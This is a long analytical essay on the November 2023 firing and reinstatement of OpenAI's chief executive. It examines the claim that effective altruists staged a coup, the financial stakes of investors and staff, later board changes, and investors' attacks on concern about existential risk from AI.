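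If employees had learned on Saturday that Murati, their own chief technology officer, had supplied most of the screenshots, it would have been hard to blame an outside movement. Instead, on Monday they saw her name at the top of a letter demanding that the directors resign. Its signatories complained that the board had replaced her as interim chief executive "against the best interests of the company". Sutskever signed it too. Within three days, the two people who had done most to document the case against Altman were publicly on his side, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had to defend a decision that those two had apparently disowned.

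Fear of lawsuits may also have played a part. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported Toner's complaint that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. Altman was worried too, and texted Murati that the directors might be preparing "crazy lawsuits against me". People who expect a lawsuit have good reason to publish as little as possible. This is a guess about the directors' reasoning, but it fits the two statements, which contained so little that almost nobody could dispute them.

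In *OpenAI*, a post about Sutskever's deposition, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the directors would have won if they had been forthcoming from the start and had otherwise handled the firing well. That may be too generous, because the staff had financial reasons to want Altman back whatever he had done. Still, if the directors had published two or three examples, such as the undisclosed startup fund or the false statement about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review, journalists would probably have spent the weekend asking Altman about them rather than looking into the directors, as they did.

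### What Altman's allies said

In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into the conduct of Altman's allies. They reported that Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist advising Altman, called the firing a coup by effective altruists. They also reported that Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, suggested to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that EA might be a cause, and that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, passed criticism of the board to Swisher.

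According to *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a WNYC Studios interview with the two reporters, they see the firing as key to understanding Altman and the problems with his leadership. Their investigation is therefore critical of Altman, and it appeared more than two years after the events. Still, it attributes specific statements to named people, which most theories about a campaign against EA can't do.

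Lehane matters most here because he reportedly gave the full EA-coup account. He was also a professional in political communication and would have known the value of naming a culprit. If the firing was a coup by ideologues, they would have to defend themselves, instead of the chief executive having to answer the charge that he lied.

Hoffman's suggestion to Nadella looks more like a former director's best guess than part of a publicity campaign. Hoffman had served on OpenAI's board with Toner and McCauley and could have known about their ties to EA firsthand. He also sat on Microsoft's board, and Nadella, who had almost no warning of the firing, needed to find out why it had happened. Yet their conversation may have had more practical effect than any newspaper article, because Nadella was about to offer jobs to Altman and all of OpenAI's staff.

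Chesky's messages show that Altman's friends passed criticism to a journalist with a large following, but not that the criticism concerned EA or that Chesky was the person "on the Sam side" whom Swisher quoted on Friday. The board had given its critics plenty of other things to object to, including how hastily it fired Altman and that it gave Microsoft a minute's notice.

### The account reaches the press

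Over the weekend The Economist published *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023). The article said the reasons for the firing were unclear to outsiders, and mentioned rumours about Altman's side projects and about his expanding OpenAI's products too quickly to consider safety. But the line under the headline was "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance", and someone who read only that far would have thought the firing was part of a war between two camps.

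On Monday morning, a headline linked the crisis to EA. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, wrote for Fortune's cryptocurrency newsletter, whose readers had lived through the collapse of FTX a year earlier. He opened with the coincidence that OpenAI and FTX both had a founder named Sam. His evidence was that Toner and McCauley had ties to EA and that Sutskever behaved like a spiritual leader. For the second point, he drew on a report in The Atlantic that Sutskever had led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" and burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with the wrong goals.

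The effigy anecdote shows that Sutskever took misaligned AI seriously, but it does not connect him to EA. Roberts acknowledged that it was unclear whether Sutskever belonged to the movement, and wrote that it was "hard to know for sure" how much the movement had contributed. He still predicted that the affair would make EA even less popular. That prediction was probably right, and it did not depend on whether EA was responsible.

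Roberts also quoted Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who had complained that if this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. Armstrong's claim was conditional, but it treated effective altruists, people who want AI slowed down and people who work on AI safety as one group. A safety researcher with no interest in EA philanthropy and no wish to slow AI down could be stigmatized by this association.

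Other commentators made the same connection at about the same time. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* that the real story "may be" the directors' concerns about AI safety, which it traced to EA's outsized influence in Silicon Valley. The headline stated EA's role as fact. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, blamed the movement in an article of his own. On Tuesday, DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023) suggested that EA ideals "may have" influenced the decision, though its headline described effective altruists as running the company.

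Reporters could have told the story differently. Axios' *How tensions over profitability at OpenAI turned into a full-blown crisis* (2023), published the same Monday, attributed the crisis to the tension between a nonprofit and the for-profit business it controlled. That explanation relied on facts anyone could check and required no theory about the directors' beliefs. It could not explain why the tension led to a firing that Friday and not a year earlier, but it was no less complete than the account that blamed effective altruism.

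Semafor, a news startup, published the most detailed version on Tuesday 21 November. It reported that three of OpenAI's six directors had "deep ties" to EA, naming D'Angelo along with Toner and McCauley, and that Sutskever held views generally sympathetic to it. That would put a majority of the board, four of the six, on EA's side or close to it. The article also reported that Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and prominent EA backer, was questioning the merits of running companies on the movement's philosophy. Some effective altruists replied that Tallinn had said only that such governance arrangements were not enough.

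Semafor mainly criticized EA's competence. It argued that EA suffered from a "strange detachment from practical expertise" and that its followers did better on message boards than in boardrooms. This criticism differs from the claim that the firing was an EA coup. Inexperienced directors can mishandle a justified firing, so their clumsiness does not show that they acted out of fear.

The story reached the Wall Street Journal on Wednesday 22 November, in *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023). In the rest of the headline, the newspaper stated that the belief had "fueled the blowup at OpenAI". Two days earlier, Roberts had been unsure whether EA contributed at all, and the directors had published nothing in between that could have settled the matter. Also on 22 November, Reuters published its report about Q*, so readers could now attribute the crisis to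 a frightening movement, a frightening machine, or both.

### What supports the account

The account of the firing as an EA coup had some basis. Toner and McCauley had close ties to the movement, and together they cast half of the votes for the firing. OpenAI had also made those ties look worse than they were by denying them. Before the crisis, the company claimed that "none of their board members are effective altruists", which the journalist Garrison Lovely, who was not hostile to the directors, called "bullshit".

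OpenAI's denial of a connection with EA strengthened suspicions of a plot, because readers who learned about the two directors' backgrounds that week would have felt that someone had been hiding them. OpenAI evidently thought the connection was worth denying while Altman was still in charge, so the label already carried some stigma before the board acted. FTX is the obvious reason.

Toner had also said that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, which sounds fanatical to almost anyone who works for a company. The staff letter of 20 November quoted the remark to the board without naming her, so it became public while employees were still deciding what to do. Sutskever later testified that she had put the point even more directly than his paraphrase did.

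Toner's remark about the company's destruction was less strange under OpenAI's rules, since the Charter put humanity ahead of the company. Less than two months earlier, Casey Newton of Platformer had asked her on stage whether she would really halt OpenAI's work on AGI if circumstances called for it. He thought the question reasonable because the company's documents gave her board that power. Toner was also responding to executives who had themselves raised the prospect of destruction, and she refused to treat their warning as decisive.

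The remark can be defended in principle, but nobody had shown that weekend that the world would be safer if OpenAI collapsed and its staff moved to Microsoft under Altman, where no nonprofit board would supervise them. Toner's critics could reasonably conclude that she gave the company's survival very little weight, but not that she had fired Altman to destroy it.

The talks with Anthropic looked suspicious for a similar reason. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was by then married to Karnofsky, Toner's predecessor on the board, and a merger would probably have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies. The talks could therefore look like an attempt by effective altruists to hand an opponent's company to their friends.

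The discussion of a merger with Anthropic was brief, and what happened remains in dispute. Sutskever testified that Anthropic expressed "excitement", that the idea soon failed because of practical obstacles, and that the other directors were much more supportive than he was. He also said Toner had suggested it. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* records that Toner publicly called this part of his testimony "false". She said she was not the one who made the call with Anthropic happen, and she disagreed that other directors had favoured a merger.

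Neither Sutskever nor Toner disputes that a call took place. Sutskever was under oath while Toner was posting on social media, which gives his account some added weight, but he was recalling a chaotic weekend after nearly two years and had admitted to gaps in his memory elsewhere. The timing of the call matters more than their disagreement. By then OpenAI's executives expected the company to collapse, and a merger with a safety-minded competitor was one way to save its work. If the directors had fired Altman to bring about a merger, they would probably have approached Anthropic beforehand and had more to show for it than a call.

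Shear's appointment late on Sunday also encouraged suspicion that the board wanted a doomer in charge. DailyAI pointed out that he shared some of the directors' fears about AI. He seemed to Altman's side to come from nowhere, and Murati described him to Altman as a "rando twitch guy".

But the directors had first appointed Murati, on Friday, and her job had been to turn OpenAI's research into technology that people could use. They looked for someone else only when she started working for Altman's return. Shear also wrote that he was "not crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models, a condition Axios noted at the time. A board trying to stop the company from building dangerous AI would probably not have agreed to that condition.

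### Where the account fails

On the Wednesday, Lovely rebutted Semafor in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* He had no access to the memos or the testimony, and used evidence that other journalists could have gathered that week.

Lovely began with D'Angelo. Semafor claimed that D'Angelo had "deep ties" to EA on the grounds that he had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funds Open Philanthropy, that he sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana, and that he had echoed EA's concerns about AI. Semafor gave no source for the last of these. Lovely asked several long-standing effective altruists, and none thought D'Angelo was one of them. He also searched the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where Toner's name had come up 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's never.

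The count is a crude test, since a person can hold a movement's views without anyone discussing him on its website. But it is a better test than whether he sits on the board of a company whose founder gives money to EA, because that standard would give much of Silicon Valley deep ties to some movement.

Lovely also objected to the claim about Sutskever. If everyone who thinks AI might cause human extinction is "generally sympathetic to EA", he asked, what about Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking, who both worried about intelligent machines? This is a good point, because Semafor had treated a belief that some effective altruists hold as evidence of sympathy with the movement. Altman had signed the extinction statement that May, so by the same reasoning he would have been a sympathizer too, and the firing would have been a dispute among sympathizers.

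Since D'Angelo and Sutskever were outside the effective altruism movement, anyone who blames it has to explain how the two effective altruists, Toner and McCauley, persuaded them. Lovely noted that both men held senior positions at companies they had helped to found. They were too experienced to be easily led astray, and Lovely thought that "primarily blaming EA seems like a stretch".

Lovely agreed that EA would benefit from more respect for experience, and he called the execution of the firing "botched". He also found the comparison with Bankman-Fried ironic. In 2018 some effective altruists at Bankman-Fried's trading firm had tried to force him out for dishonesty and reckless risk-taking, but they lacked the power and resigned instead. People later blamed EA for trusting him, and they blamed it again when two effective altruists at OpenAI helped to remove a chief executive they believed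 to be dishonest. Lovely also noted that Semafor had brought up Bankman-Fried's role in EA without disclosing that he had once been its biggest outside investor, providing $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch.

The court record has since greatly strengthened Lovely's argument with evidence he could not have had. Sutskever had written the case against Altman, yet when OpenAI's lawyer asked him about Toner's connection with Open Philanthropy, he said he had only "vague knowledge" of it. He also said he had spoken with Toner and McCauley infrequently in 2023 before the discussions about Altman began. These answers would be surprising if he had led an effective altruist plot. Most of Toner's examples of Altman's conduct would also have troubled a board that had never heard of effective altruism.

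Only a much smaller claim is defensible. Two of the four directors came from a movement that takes AI catastrophe seriously. That background may have made them less patient with a chief executive whose word they doubted, and it may have made Toner more willing than most directors to let the company fail.

### Planned message or obvious guess

Mowshowitz thinks EA was blamed deliberately. He calls making a scapegoat of EA and the wider AI safety movement "a brilliant response" because it buried the complaints about Altman and justified replacing the board. It did have those effects, but the story could have helped Altman without anyone inventing it for that purpose. Mowshowitz, who shares many of the movement's worries about AI, infers the plan mainly from how well things turned out for Altman.

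Roberts relied on the directors' known affiliations and an anecdote from The Atlantic, and Semafor based its case about D'Angelo on his career and his seat on another company's board. Any journalist could easily have gathered this without Lehane's help. If Altman's allies had planted the idea, reporters would probably have printed details that only an insider could give them, such as a director's private remark about EA. Employees did not need a strategist to tell them about the movement either, because many of OpenAI's own safety staff had been early followers of EA.

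Lightcap's note also counts against the theory of a plan. If Altman's side had agreed by Saturday to blame a safety-obsessed movement, it was careless to let the chief operating officer tell the entire staff that safety had nothing to do with the firing. They may have settled on that message later, or Lightcap may not have been part of the effort. But the note makes it unlikely that everyone who wanted Altman back had agreed on one explanation that weekend.

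The directors' real reasons were also easy to mistake for fear of AI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarizes Farrow and Marantz's finding that some board members read the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted, though his role "entrusted him with the future of humanity". This was a judgement about Altman's honesty, but someone who heard only the part about the future of humanity, and who knew where Toner and McCauley had worked, could believe the EA-coup account in good faith.

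Many people probably guessed independently that effective altruism was to blame, based on public facts and fresh memories of FTX. Some of Altman's allies probably made the same guess or heard it from others, and repeated it to influential people. Lehane's reported words are good evidence that at least one professional promoted this account during the crisis. There is no comparable evidence that he or anyone else in Altman's circle originated it, or that those who repeated it thought it was false.

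OpenAI later used the story more deliberately. In October 2025 its lawyer asked Sutskever a series of questions linking Toner to Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy to Karnofsky, Karnofsky to his wife, Daniela Amodei, and Amodei to Anthropic. Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questions were irrelevant and a waste of time.

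## What investors and employees stood to lose

OpenAI had told its investors in writing that its mission came before their financial interests and that they might lose their entire investment. In November 2023, four directors whom the investors could not vote out fired the chief executive, and within three days some investors were speaking of their stakes as worthless.

An investor could conclude from this that it is dangerous to back a company whose board owes shareholders nothing. That lesson is about corporate structure and would hold whatever cause the directors supported. An investor who believed the EA-coup account could also conclude that people who worry about AI should not serve on boards, and only this conclusion would stigmatize the worry itself.

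### The share sale

When the board acted, OpenAI's employees were weeks away from a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy shares from existing holders. The venture firm Thrive Capital, OpenAI's second-largest shareholder after Microsoft, was leading the purchase at a company valuation of $86 billion, about three times the valuation at which Microsoft had invested in January. The Information reported that the buyers planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. Split evenly among some 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each. The actual amounts would have varied widely, and former employees and outside investors could sell too, but for many of the staff this was probably the most money they had ever stood to receive.

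The sale's prospects depended on Altman's chances of returning. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected either no sale or a lower price. By that night the sale seemed safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman back. On Monday, after Microsoft announced that it was hiring him, Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the deal "as good as dead" unless he returned. On Wednesday, with his return agreed, it was back on track at $86 billion. OpenAI's models hadn't changed during the week, so the buyers were evidently paying for Altman and the people who would leave with him. Every employee with shares therefore had a financial reason to want him back, unrelated to his honesty or to AI risk.

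Other deals stalled. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that sellers had been offering blocks of private OpenAI shares at valuations above $100 billion. Those sales dried up on the Friday, with hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions pending. A second tender offer, planned for early 2024 to let early investors sell, was also in doubt.

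The venture firms were in a worse position than the employees. Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive had put hundreds of millions of dollars into OpenAI, and Shontell called them perhaps the biggest losers at that point. They might have funded a new company run by Altman and Brockman, but they could not buy into a research group inside Microsoft. If the staff followed the two men there, the firms would own part of a company with few employees left.

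Some investors considered writing their stakes down to zero, which means recording the shares as worthless in their accounts. The South China Morning Post said that this "seemed designed to pressure the board", since a write-down would make it harder for OpenAI to raise money. The zero was therefore partly a bargaining move, not a sober estimate of the company's value. But the threat was credible because the company could have collapsed. Investors also considered suing the directors, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI investors consider suing board after Altman's ouster*, although they had weak legal grounds.

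### Microsoft and the customers

Microsoft's shares fell by nearly 3% after the announcement on Friday. On Monday, with Altman and Brockman apparently joining the company, the shares rose by more than 2% to a record high. Shareholders seem to have thought that Microsoft might do quite well if OpenAI collapsed, since it would get most of the staff without paying for the company. Shontell pointed out that Microsoft might still owe OpenAI billions and could lose part of what it had already invested. Even so, Microsoft had a better alternative than any other investor, and could use it to pressure the board.

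OpenAI's customers also looked for alternatives. The Information reported that more than 100 of them contacted Anthropic over the weekend, and that others approached Google Cloud and the startup Cohere. Many considered moving to Microsoft's Azure service, which offered copies of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's customers did not leave en masse. In the messages that Altman and Taylor sent to staff after the crisis, Altman wrote that the company "did not lose a single customer". He had a strong incentive to say so, and customers could have added a second supplier without dropping OpenAI. PYMNTS described the crisis as reinforcing an existing trend of companies licensing AI from several vendors. *ChatGPT Competitors See Opportunity in Management Churn* quotes the chief information officer of Rocket Mortgage, a home-loan company, as saying that the upheaval "did not change our AI strategy".

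The many customers who turned to Anthropic that weekend were afraid that OpenAI might cease to exist by Monday. They are unlikely to have been avoiding suppliers who feared misaligned AI, because Anthropic was at least as open about that fear as OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and its chief executive had signed the extinction statement in May.

### The staff letter

The directors had expected pressure from investors and the press. They misjudged how employees would react, partly because senior executives had brought them many of the complaints about Altman, according to people familiar with their thinking.

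Reports of how many employees signed the letter of 20 November differ because people were still signing it. Late that morning, Shontell counted more than 500 signatures from about 700 employees. The South China Morning Post reported more than 700 out of roughly 770. Later accounts usually give 745 of 770, or about 97%. Shontell's workforce figure of about 700 looks like a loose estimate.

The signatories said they could not work with people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". They demanded that every director resign and that Altman return, and threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. Shontell wrote that, as she understood it, one of the venture firms, which she did not name, had helped draft the letter. Even if she was right, the employees may have been sincere.

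Money is the most obvious explanation for the employees' threat to resign. The share sale depended on Altman, and employees risked little by threatening to leave, because Microsoft had jobs waiting and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any researcher who quit. But nearly all of them had this financial motive, so we can't infer from it how much money influenced any one person's decision.

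Others saw loyalty in the employees' response. Before the letter came out, many employees posted the same sentence online, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman replied to several of them with hearts. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, recalled the episode as showing an organisation "marching in lockstep, aligned around a common mission". She was writing six months later because that unity had gone, so if the employees had acted out of loyalty, much of it was short-lived.

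The 97% signing rate may also reflect pressure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign and whom OpenAI later dismissed, has said that there was pressure to sign. He agreed that the board should resign, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. By the end only about 25 employees had not signed, and anyone who expected Altman to return could infer that he would be able to identify them.

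The best evidence about a signatory's reasons is the May 2026 testimony of Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and testified for Musk's side. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which quotes a Business Insider report, says she supported Altman's reinstatement only because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to AI safety. She told the jury she had seen Altman's return as the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart.

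Campbell had reason to play down any enthusiasm for Altman. By 2026 she had left OpenAI, which had dissolved her team, and was testifying for Musk, Altman's opponent. But her reasoning makes sense given what employees knew that Monday. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, and it had no charter that put humanity ahead of its shareholders. She also conceded under questioning that Musk's AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, which did not help Musk's side.

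Sutskever too testified that he signed the letter to save the company, Fortune (2026) reported. So at least two people who took misaligned AI very seriously signed to prevent a collapse, and the letter's 745 signatures can't all count as votes against concern about AI safety.

Some signatories surely did reject what they took to be the board's values. In the letter, the signatories quoted Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, in order to shock readers. But they also claimed OpenAI's mission as their own, accusing the directors of lacking care for "our mission", and they did not argue in the letter that the dangers of AI are imaginary.

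Investors and executives elsewhere, who did not have Campbell's testimony, saw a board fire a chief executive and almost the entire staff prepare to leave. The practical conclusion for anyone running an AI company was that employees could destroy it faster than any regulator, and that a board had very little power if it could not explain itself to its staff.

### Who controlled OpenAI afterwards

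The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO* reported that Altman had told investors he wanted a new board and a new governance structure if he returned. It also reported that he was telling friends it was ridiculous that the major shareholders had no say, although six months earlier, in the Senate, he had presented the board's independence from investors as a virtue. Microsoft, too, wanted the directors to resign, and wanted changes to ensure that nothing like this could happen again.

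Investors and employees got part of what they asked for. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. The departing directors secured an independent investigation and an assurance that Altman would not rejoin the board, but he rejoined in March 2024, after the investigation ended.

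Ties to effective altruism don't fully explain which directors lost their seats. Both directors with ties to the movement left the board, but so did Sutskever, who had none, while D'Angelo voted the same way and stayed. In the Financial Times article *Share sale set to test financial impact of OpenAI’s leadership turmoil*, Anat Alon-Beck, a professor of corporate law, called it "not good" that one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman was still on the board. She objected to how D'Angelo had voted, an objection that would apply to a director with any beliefs.

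Campbell told the court she had been concerned that the new board members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice. Microsoft also had more influence than its observer seat would suggest. Jurors saw text messages in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible directors, Courthouse News reported, though the messages do not prove that Nadella chose anyone.

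### Two lessons

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, wrote of the board change, "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost." His column, available on Portside as *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, described a fight between people who see AI as a profitable tool and people who see it as something like an alien life form that might kill everyone. He thought the outcome was perhaps inevitable with so much money at stake. He wrote that any cautious members of the new board would have no veto and no power to shut the company down in an instant.

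Roose's account of the fight has the same weakness as the EA-coup account, because it turns a dispute about Altman's honesty into one about the speed of AI. He was also wrong about the law, since the nonprofit still controlled the company and a majority of its directors could still fire the chief executive. But he was right in practice, because everybody now knew what would probably happen if they tried. He told a very large readership in his column that fear of AI had been on the losing side.

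Semafor used Jaan Tallinn's remarks as evidence against effective altruism, but he said the crisis had shown how fragile such voluntary arrangements were, and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. Someone can believe this and be more worried about AI than before. McCauley testified that when she joined the board she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit "structured to resist pressure from investors", but the board resisted for about five days. If a board cannot hold out against investors and employees, anyone who wants a check on AI companies has to look for it elsewhere, most obviously in law.

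Roose and Tallinn both thought the board had been too weak, and neither said that concern about AI was foolish. An investor could accept everything they wrote and still fund a company run by people who feared misaligned AI, as long as those people could not destroy it overnight.

### Whether investors acted on it

In *OpenAI Is Still an $86 Billion Nonprofit*, a column excerpted by OODA Loop, Matt Levine wrote that the crisis might lower or raise OpenAI's valuation. The company might be worth less than before because investors had seen its value briefly fall to zero. Or it might be worth more, because its flaws had always been there and Altman's victory would make it "less weird and nonprofit-y and afraid of its own shadow".

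Investors went ahead with the share sale at the old price after the crisis, which suggests that the two effects roughly cancelled out or that few buyers thought hard about either. In May 2024 Goldman still called OpenAI an $80 billion startup. By April 2025 it was worth $300 billion, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose* (2025).

Investors wanted a different structure. Within days of Altman's return, two of them told the Financial Times that it could lead to a simpler company with a clearer focus on returns. Because they said this at the time, it is the most direct evidence that investors connected the crisis with reform. It shows that they hoped for reform, but not that they later made it a condition.

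Later investors did set conditions. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 reportedly won the right to ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. These terms gave investors a great deal of leverage over the nonprofit. However, any connection to the events of November 2023 is only an inference, and there is a simpler explanation for the terms.

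Investors would have wanted OpenAI's cap on profits gone even if the board had never fired anyone. Levine once estimated that the old caps would let investors collect about $272 billion in all, and Mowshowitz repeats the figure in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI was valued at more than that. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it was restructuring because it needed to raise more capital.

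The restructuring's outcome is also easier to explain by investors' interest in money than by fear driving them to take control. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but appeared to be removing the cap on investors' returns. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI Can’t Have It Both Ways With the Money*, remarked that investors might be cheering the most. If investors mainly wanted to prevent a nonprofit board from ever again firing the chief executive, they failed. At the trial Schizer, Musk's paid expert, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2025 deal without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion.

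The crisis more likely influenced the membership of the boards. In 2026 the nonprofit had eight directors, including Altman, and all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the board of the for-profit business. OpenAI had kept a formal place for safety oversight, but seven of the eight people who would have to decide whether the company had betrayed its mission were also responsible for running it as a business. That arrangement makes a repeat of November 2023 much less likely. Investors who remembered the crisis presumably found this reassuring, but there is no direct evidence that they asked for it.

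## How accelerationists and venture capitalists used the crisis

Some investors blamed concern about existential risk from AI, as well as the four directors who had removed Altman. On Monday 20 November 2023, with most of OpenAI's staff threatening to follow Altman out, Vinod Khosla published an opinion article in The Information, a technology news site. His firm, Khosla Ventures, was OpenAI's first venture investor, as the article disclosed. According to the article's subtitle, "misplaced concern about existential risk" was getting in the way of human potential. Most people with that concern had never met OpenAI's directors, and some worked for Altman.

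### Khosla's argument

Khosla began with the directors. He mocked "fancy titles" such as director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which was Toner's job. He wrote that the board members' "religion" of effective altruism, and its "misapplication", could have set back the benefits of AI. He did not lay out his reasoning step by step, but it seems to go like this:

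1. The directors held a quasi-religious belief, effective altruism.
2. That belief, or a misapplication of it, led them to fire Altman.
3. The firing endangered the benefits of AI, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.
4. Therefore, concern about existential risk from AI is misplaced.

The first premise is true of only two of the four directors. The word "religion" also implies that effective altruists accept the danger of AI on faith. Khosla gave no support for that claim, and Altman himself had signed the extinction statement that May.

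Khosla offered no evidence for the second premise either. As an investor he may have heard things privately, but the memos and sworn testimony point to a loss of trust in Altman. His word "misapplication" also weakens his case, because if the directors misapplied effective altruism, the fault may be theirs rather than the philosophy's.

The third premise is the strongest. OpenAI was close to collapse on the day Khosla published, and the directors had caused it. But he treated OpenAI's future as the future of AI. Microsoft had offered to hire the whole staff, and Google and Anthropic were building similar systems. If OpenAI had failed, another company might still have produced the free doctors, somewhat later.

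The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. If a hospital board panicked over infections and fired a good surgeon, its mistake would not show that infections are harmless. Likewise, whether people could lose control of a powerful AI system depends on facts about AI, not on whether four directors handled a dismissal badly.

Khosla had a separate argument, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI* quotes at length. He compared AI to the steam engine, saying that AI would multiply expertise as the engine had multiplied muscle. He also ranked the dangers facing humanity, calling the risk of sentient AI destroying the world "vanishingly small", like that of an asteroid strike, and rating biological warfare a medium risk. The large risks, in his view, were a technologically superior China, cyberwar, and AI that manipulates voters.

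Khosla's ranking of asteroid and AI risk can be judged separately from the board's actions. Astronomers can use craters and asteroid tracking to estimate how often large asteroids hit the earth. Nobody has a comparable record for machines more capable than people, so his comparison is a guess. His focus on "sentient" AI is also mistaken, because the paperclip machine could be dangerous without feelings if it had a bad goal and enough ability to pursue it.

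The ranking also shows that Khosla took seriously the danger of people using AI against other people. He put only the danger from AI itself in the same class as asteroids. An executive who wanted his money could have freely discussed the risk of bioweapons with him.

One reader on Slashdot dismissed Khosla's article as a rich man protecting his investment. Another replied that a profit motive "doesn't make him wrong", which is true, though the motive was large. Khosla had invested $50 million in OpenAI, and he could receive as much as $5 billion under the company's cap on returns.

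### What Khosla said before and after

Khosla had formed his view of existential risk before he could cite the firing as an example. On 15 November, two days before the firing, the journalist Eric Newcomer interviewed him on stage at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit. In the recording, published as Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* (2023), Khosla complained about academics "who have nothing to do but be academic". He called talk of sentient AI "nonsensical", and said the chance of such an AI "going wild" in the next 10 or 15 years was about the same as that of an asteroid strike. He repeated the word "nonsensical" and the asteroid comparison in his article five days later.

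In the same interview, Khosla explained why he had backed OpenAI when it looked like a science project. An investor can lose only the money he puts into a bet but can make a hundred times as much, so Khosla could lose 49 bets out of 50 and still do well. People who worry about extinction apply similar arithmetic to losses, arguing that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention. Khosla's case for ignoring the danger therefore depends entirely on it being as unlikely as an asteroid strike, and he never justified that estimate.

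Newcomer also asked whether OpenAI's nonprofit structure had worried him. "People get hung up on structure," Khosla said, calling this the wrong way to look at a company that might change the world. On 1 December, two weeks after the firing, he said the same structure had made OpenAI "almost impossible to diligence", meaning to investigate before investing. Fortune (2023) reported that the investment was twice as large as any other initial bet he had made in 40 years.

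The two remarks are compatible, since Khosla could have known that the structure was odd and invested anyway. But they help to explain whom he blamed. Blaming the directors' "religion" put the fault on them alone, while blaming the structure would also have implicated the people who designed it and the investors who accepted it, including Khosla. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, had no money at stake and drew a lesson about structure: "Don't have weird corporate structures."

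Reid Hoffman, who had spoken just before Khosla on 15 November, also rejected the case for worrying about extinction, but he called the people who make it "serious and earnest". He said he had not signed the extinction statement because it treated AI as one more danger alongside pandemics, although AI might also help to prevent pandemics and deflect asteroids. He said people should ask whether AI raises or lowers the total risk to humanity, and he thought it lowered it. Someone who fears misaligned AI can respond by disputing that estimate. Hoffman disagreed with the argument without implying that its supporters were unfit to run a company.

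Hoffman and Khosla still differed after the crisis. At a Fortune conference on 12 December, Hoffman called the firing "a failure of board governance", while Khosla said that "misinformed board members" had applied "the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk of sentient AI killing people is "not worthy of conversation"* (Robison, 2023) quoted him as ranking China orders of magnitude above that risk. He did give a reason, again citing the asteroid. But an audience of executives had now heard from a famous investor that the subject did not deserve discussion, and that people who took it seriously had nearly wrecked the most valuable AI startup in the world.

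### The accelerationists' weekend

Accelerationists reacted sooner than Khosla. On the night of Friday 17 November, about eight hours after the firing, the young AI entrepreneur Christian Lewis posted, "We really are at war now." He called the firing a "doomer terrorist opening salvo", according to Dodds's early 2024 article for The Independent, *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*. A popular Elon Musk fan account announced that the doomers had won. At that point the board had published one statement, which was about Altman's candour.

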